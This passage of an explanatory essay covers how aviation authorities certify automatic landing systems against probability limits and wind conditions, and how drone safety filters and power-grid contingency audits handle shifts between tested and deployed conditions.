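| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
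| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose a variable is at its worst in a share $s$ of landings, and the aircraft then lands too short with probability $q$. The average limit alone requires only

$$s\,q \le 10^{-6}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{10^{-6}}{s}$$

If the worst value occurs in one landing in 1,000, $q$ could be as high as one in 1,000. An airline that often flew in that condition would then have short landings far more often than the average. The second limit caps $q$ at one in 100,000, which adds protection whenever the worst value occurs in fewer than one landing in ten.

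If the failure rate were limited to 1 percent on average and 10 percent in the worst wind, the landing controller at site A would pass the average test but not the worst-case test. It fails in 0.47 percent of all landings there and in 20 percent of landings in strong wind. A controller that passed both tests could fail in at most 10 percent of landings at any site, however often strong wind occurred, provided the other conditions stayed the same.

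This protection covers an error in one variable's frequency, but not hazards that arrive together. If rainstorms always cause both strong wind and a blinded camera, and the controller fails whenever the two coincide, it will fail in every rainstorm. A test that holds the wind at its worst but draws camera faults independently, in 5 percent of runs, would measure a failure rate of only 5 percent.

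EASA treats wind differently from the other variables. With wind at its worst, the acceptable probability is the average limit "factored by the cumulative probability of reported wind". The wording is ambiguous, but if it means dividing the average limit by the share of landings with at least that much wind, a wind that occurs in 1 percent of landings would have a limit of one in 10,000. Those landings would add at most one in a million to the average failure probability. But an airport with ten times as many landings in such wind could have ten times as many failures from it. On this reading, the rule protects least against wind, although wind is one of the variables most likely to differ between sites.

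The average limits cover all the runways an aircraft may use. For a particular runway whose slope, altitude and guidance signals are known, EASA allows the worst-case limits as the criterion. A difficult runway may therefore have up to ten times the average failure rate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same limits for expected conditions in its circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued on 20 May 2026. This circular and a companion on operations replace *AC 120-28D* (1999), but systems approved under the old circular keep their approval. For satellite-based guidance, the FAA adds a limit of one in 100,000 for most types of unsafe touchdown under any navigation error that a fault could cause. To meet this limit, the manufacturer may not argue that such faults are rare, but may include the probability that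 monitoring equipment detects them.

Neither set of numbers is strictly binding. The FAA says conformity with its circular is voluntary, and EASA allows other values if an aircraft's characteristics justify them. But EASA's certification specification does require testing both the expected distribution and the worst value of one variable.

### Who supplies the wind, and who checks it?

Both authorities provide wind models for the simulations. The FAA's models include charts of how often the mean wind exceeds given speeds over a year, and charts of the winds reported when aircraft land. These two distributions can differ because pilots may wait or divert in bad weather. A manufacturer may use another model if the FAA accepts it. The US rules for structural loads, described earlier, also prescribe the gusts and turbulence.

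Flight tests cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a million landings. Manufacturers have typically made about 100 test landings, and 100 landings without a failure show a reliability of at least 97 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million landings without a failure. EASA therefore uses simulation to support the estimated failure probability, and checks the simulation against flight tests.

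A manufacturer with fewer simulated landings could fit a curve to the touchdown points and extrapolate. If the points follow a Gaussian distribution, one landing in a million falls beyond a limit set 4.75 standard deviations from the mean. If they follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, landings beyond that limit are about 600 times more frequent. One hundred test landings would include too few extreme touchdowns to show which curve is right.

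EASA and the FAA also want flight tests to reach the full steady wind used in the simulations. If that is not possible, both may accept four or more landings in at least 80 percent of that wind speed. EASA then requires evidence that these landings left enough control authority, that they matched the simulation, and that the simulation still shows a margin at the full wind. The strongest fifth of the permitted wind range may therefore be tested only in simulation.

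The wind speed credited to a test landing also depends on how the wind is measured. EASA accepts the mean wind plus half the gust reported by air traffic control, the mean recorded on board over 20 seconds around touchdown, or the recorded mean plus the strongest recorded gust. Suppose the mean is 16 knots, or about 8 metres per second, and the strongest gust adds 8 knots. If the tower and aircraft readings agree, the three methods give wind speeds of 20, 16 and 24 knots respectively. For a limit of 25 knots, the four landings need at least 20 knots of wind, so this landing could qualify under the first and third methods but not the second.

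For airport altitude, the authorities state how far approval may go beyond the tests:

| Altitude of the flight tests | Highest airport approved with simulation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 6,000 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 8,000 ft |
| 9,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

The permitted extrapolation falls from 5,000 feet to zero as the air gets thinner. A similar limit would be useful for learned controllers, because it would restrict how much of an approval may rest on simulation in conditions that nobody has flown.

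### The operational design domain of an autopilot

The approved limits go into the aircraft's flight manual. A sample page from the FAA allows automatic landing with a headwind of up to 25 knots, a glide path between 2.5 and 3.25 degrees, and the flaps at 20 or 30, but not at 25. A pilot therefore can't assume that a setting is safe because it lies between two approved ones. This restriction would make even more sense for a neural network, whose behaviour between tested conditions can be hard to predict.

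In practice, these limits are an operational design domain. A pilot can check most of them against the tower's wind report or the cockpit instruments before landing. But an airline can stay within the domain without matching the validation distribution. If it lands every day in a 24-knot headwind, it complies with a 25-knot limit, even if the wind model assumes that such headwinds are rare.

The sample manual also distinguishes limits from *demonstrated conditions*, the winds in which the system has been shown to work. A reader who assumes that every demonstrated wind is a limit, or that every limit was flown in tests, can misjudge how much evidence supports an approval.

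The FAA's basic criteria do not depend on how a manufacturer implements the landing system, so a neural network could in principle meet the touchdown limits through the same simulations as a conventional autopilot. The manufacturer must also show that any undetected malfunction preventing a safe landing or go-around is extremely improbable. A network can misinterpret an unfamiliar image without any component failing, so an analysis of component failures may not include the error. The touchdown statistics would include it only if the simulations contained similar images.

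The domain would also need more variables, because limits on wind, weight and flaps would not have excluded the morning light in which the taxiing network followed a painted side marking. The test data would then have to cover combinations of lighting, markings and starting position, in proportions that someone can justify for the airports concerned.

In Europe, EASA's AI rules are still proposals, and its work on reinforcement learning is still a concept paper. For now, a manufacturer would probably have to agree with the authority, case by case, on how to show that a flight-control network is safe.

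### Counting conditions before counting failures

After approval, an operator can check whether the assumed distribution was right. US rules require the holder of an approval to report failures, malfunctions and defects that could affect safety. These reports would not include a safe landing in an unexpectedly strong wind, so the operator also has to record the conditions of uneventful landings to make this check.

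Suppose an operator buys the landing controller because of its results at site A and uses it at site B without knowing that strong wind is more common there. The betting test described earlier can check the claim that strong wind occurs in at most 1 percent of landings. The test multiplies the stake by 15 after each landing in strong wind and reduces it by about 14 percent after each landing without strong wind. It rejects the claim when the stake reaches 20. At site B, where 15 percent of landings are in strong wind, this takes about 15 landings on average.

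A similar test could count failures, betting that the failure rate is 3.4 percent rather than 0.47 percent. At B, that stake takes about 95 landings to reach 20, and more than three of those landings fail. The test based on wind gives a warning about six times sooner, often before any landing has failed. Both calculations assume independent landings, so a week of storms could raise a false alarm about the yearly frequency, although the operator would want to know about that week anyway.

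A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each measurement with the test data and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart. It detects conditions missing from the tests, such as freezing rain, but not a change in how often a familiar condition occurs. Strong wind appeared in 1 percent of the tests at A, so the monitor might never raise an alarm for strong wind at B, where such wind is 15 times as common.

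The alarm threshold also matters because a monitor makes many checks. If it checks 30 measurements a second and each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, it raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets the vehicle move further into unfamiliar conditions before the monitor reacts.

Counting failures is almost useless at the low failure rates required of airliners. If an automatic landing system fails once in 100,000 landings instead of the certified once in a million, a test of this kind needs nearly 280,000 landings on average to detect the difference. A fleet that makes 500 automatic landings a day would take about a year and a half to reach that number, and would have two or three failures in that time. To confirm the certified rate with 95 percent confidence, the same fleet would have to operate for over 16 years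 without a failure.

Measurements from safe landings can reveal a change much sooner. If touchdown points are Gaussian and the limit for short landings is 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, a shift of half a standard deviation towards the limit raises the failure rate from one in a million to about one in 94,000. An operator who records the touchdown points has a 90 percent chance of detecting that shift within 35 landings, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. But the operator would still not know how dangerous the shift was, because the new failure rate depends on the shape of the tail. With Laplace tails, the same shift would only double the rate.

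Service records also have to use the same definition of failure as the certificate. The Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo's *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016) accepts a touchdown up to 900 metres along the runway. EASA's average limit of one in a million applies to touchdowns beyond 823 metres. An airline that counted a touchdown at 850 metres as a success could not compare its record directly with that limit.

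### Learning the disturbance during flight

A controller can also estimate a disturbance in flight and adjust its safety margin. *Neural Barriers* does this for the 38-gram drone in fan-driven wind. A small neural network learns to estimate the difference between the drone's predicted and measured motion. A safety filter uses this estimate to keep the drone at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles, and adds a margin for the estimate's error.

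The network trains on up to the last 60 seconds of flight. A form of conformal prediction that gives recent errors more weight then sets the margin, using about one second of newer data. In the most successful online version, training begins after about 20 seconds, and the estimate is close to the measured disturbance from about 35 seconds onward. Earlier work such as Neural-Fly needed 12 minutes of data from prepared flights in several winds.

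The next table gives averages over five flights for each filter. The plotted flights lasted 150 seconds.

| Safety filter | Time too close to an obstacle | Average distance from the protected zone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned model | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Two earlier adaptive filters | 53% | 6 cm |
| Online learning, starting after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Online learning, starting after 20 seconds | 0.38% | 16 cm |
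| Trained in advance on 150 seconds of flight | 0.41% | 14 cm |

Learning let the drone fly about 10 centimetres closer to the obstacles than the worst-case filter did, and far more safely than the earlier adaptive filters did. But every learning version broke the 1-metre limit at some point, despite the abstract's claim of safety "at all time". At its closest, the version that started after 4 seconds was on average about 12 centimetres inside the limit. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the abstract's claim, because the filter's margin was set to cover the estimation error with 90 percent probability.

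The flight path made learning easier. The drone repeated the same figure-eight every 25 seconds while the fans stayed in place, so it flew through the same wind again soon after learning about it. By 35 seconds it was on its second lap. Flying the drone along a street, where it would meet each gust only once, would be a harder test.

The weighting creates a further limit. If the newest error has weight $\rho$, the one before it $\rho^2$, and so on, the method can give a finite margin for a failure probability $\alpha$ only if the weights add up to at least

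$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For $\alpha$ = 10 percent, this is 9 measurements, and for one in a million it is 999,999. At the drone's 120 measurements per second, collecting that many would take more than two hours even with equal weights, and the wind would probably have changed by then. A margin that adapts within seconds can therefore support a modest level of confidence, but not the failure rates required of airliners.

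In simulation, coverage started below even the modest target of 60 percent and approached it only after about ten seconds of data. Over whole runs with several obstacles, one online version averaged about 57 percent coverage under one type of disturbance and 58 percent under another. Despite this shortfall, none of the simulated runs with the learning filters ended in a collision.

### Fresh audits on a power grid

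An operator who can find out the true result for a random sample of cases has a stronger option than estimating a disturbance. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, July 2026 preprint) presents such a method for electricity grids. A grid must withstand the loss of any single line without overloading the others. A full calculation can check the effect of each possible outage, but a large grid has well over a thousand possible outages, so operators use a quick approximate score to decide which ones they can skip.

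Manoharan first tried a fixed score threshold, chosen from past data so that at most 15 percent of skipped outages would cause an overload. This guarantee is statistical and applies to the distribution of the past data. When load rose on the three simulated grids, the threshold failed on two of them, where 50 to 86 percent of the skipped outages would have caused overloads. On the third, the score still separated safe outages from dangerous ones, and the threshold worked.

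An adaptive threshold, updated as results came in, also failed on the same two grids. On the largest grid, the score predicted no overload for 97 percent of a group of outages that would all have caused one. No threshold on that score could have separated these outages from the safe ones, short of checking every outage.

The method tests the score on each new state of the grid instead of relying on its past accuracy. It draws a random sample of outages and runs the full calculation on them. It then starts with the outages that have the safest scores and uses the sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share that would cause overloads. If the bound is at most 15 percent, it includes outages with slightly worse scores and repeats the test. It stops at the first group that fails. The operator runs the full calculation on outages above the last accepted threshold and skips it for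 the rest.

The results below are for the largest grid after a controller had changed its operating point:

| Method | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Full calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every outage that the score predicts is safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| Fixed threshold from past data | 67.1% | Below 1% |
| Check the outages with the worst scores | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

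Checking the outages with the worst scores also kept the figure below 15 percent, but an operator would not have known in advance that checking 47 percent was enough. How much checking the audit requires is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 23 percent for the same grid in what seems to be a similar test.

The controller itself can cause the shift. On the medium-sized grid, replacing a simple dispatch rule with one that minimised cost raised the share of dangerous outages from 30 to 61 percent. A threshold calibrated under the old rule then let through 16.6 percent, just above the limit. The audit kept that figure at 4.3 percent, but needed 84 percent of the full calculations. With the audit, a less useful score increased computing time instead of reducing safety. Neither rule was a trained neural network, and Manoharan leaves testing one to future work.

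The audit works under any distribution of grid states, without predicting tomorrow's load, because its only randomness comes from the operator's sampling of outages. By the zero-failure rule, if no sampled outage causes an overload, the sample must contain at least 15 outages to show with 90 percent confidence that at most 15 percent of outages cause overloads, and 45 to lower that limit to 5 percent. A limit of one in a million would require about 2.3 million outages, but even the largest grid has only about 1,750, so the operator would have to check them all.

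The 90 percent confidence applies to each grid state separately. If the grid changed every five minutes, there would be 288 audits a day, and up to a tenth of them could miss the limit. For 90 percent confidence in all 288 at once, the smallest sample for a 15 percent limit rises from 15 to 50.

A drone cannot copy this directly. The grid operator can calculate the effect of an outage without causing it, and Manoharan treats the full calculation as correct. A drone could simulate a random sample of possible gusts before each manoeuvre, but this would only test the controller against the gusts assumed by the wind model. The drone would still need real measurements to check that model.

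### The first gust

Onboard measurements cannot detect a gust before it reaches the vehicle. Huang estimates that a sudden wind of 8 metres per second accelerates his 27-gram drone at about 8 metres per second squared. Without correction, the drone moves 1 metre in the first half second. An estimator that needs 35 seconds to learn the wind is too slow to counter this, and even Tang and colleagues' faster estimator uses about a third of a second of readings.

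Feedback can start correcting the drone's motion before an estimator has identified the gust, but only if the drone has enough thrust and distance from obstacles when the gust arrives. A sensor upwind could provide earlier warning. Without one, the operator has to set the wind limit and clearance before take-off by assuming how strong the strongest gust will be.
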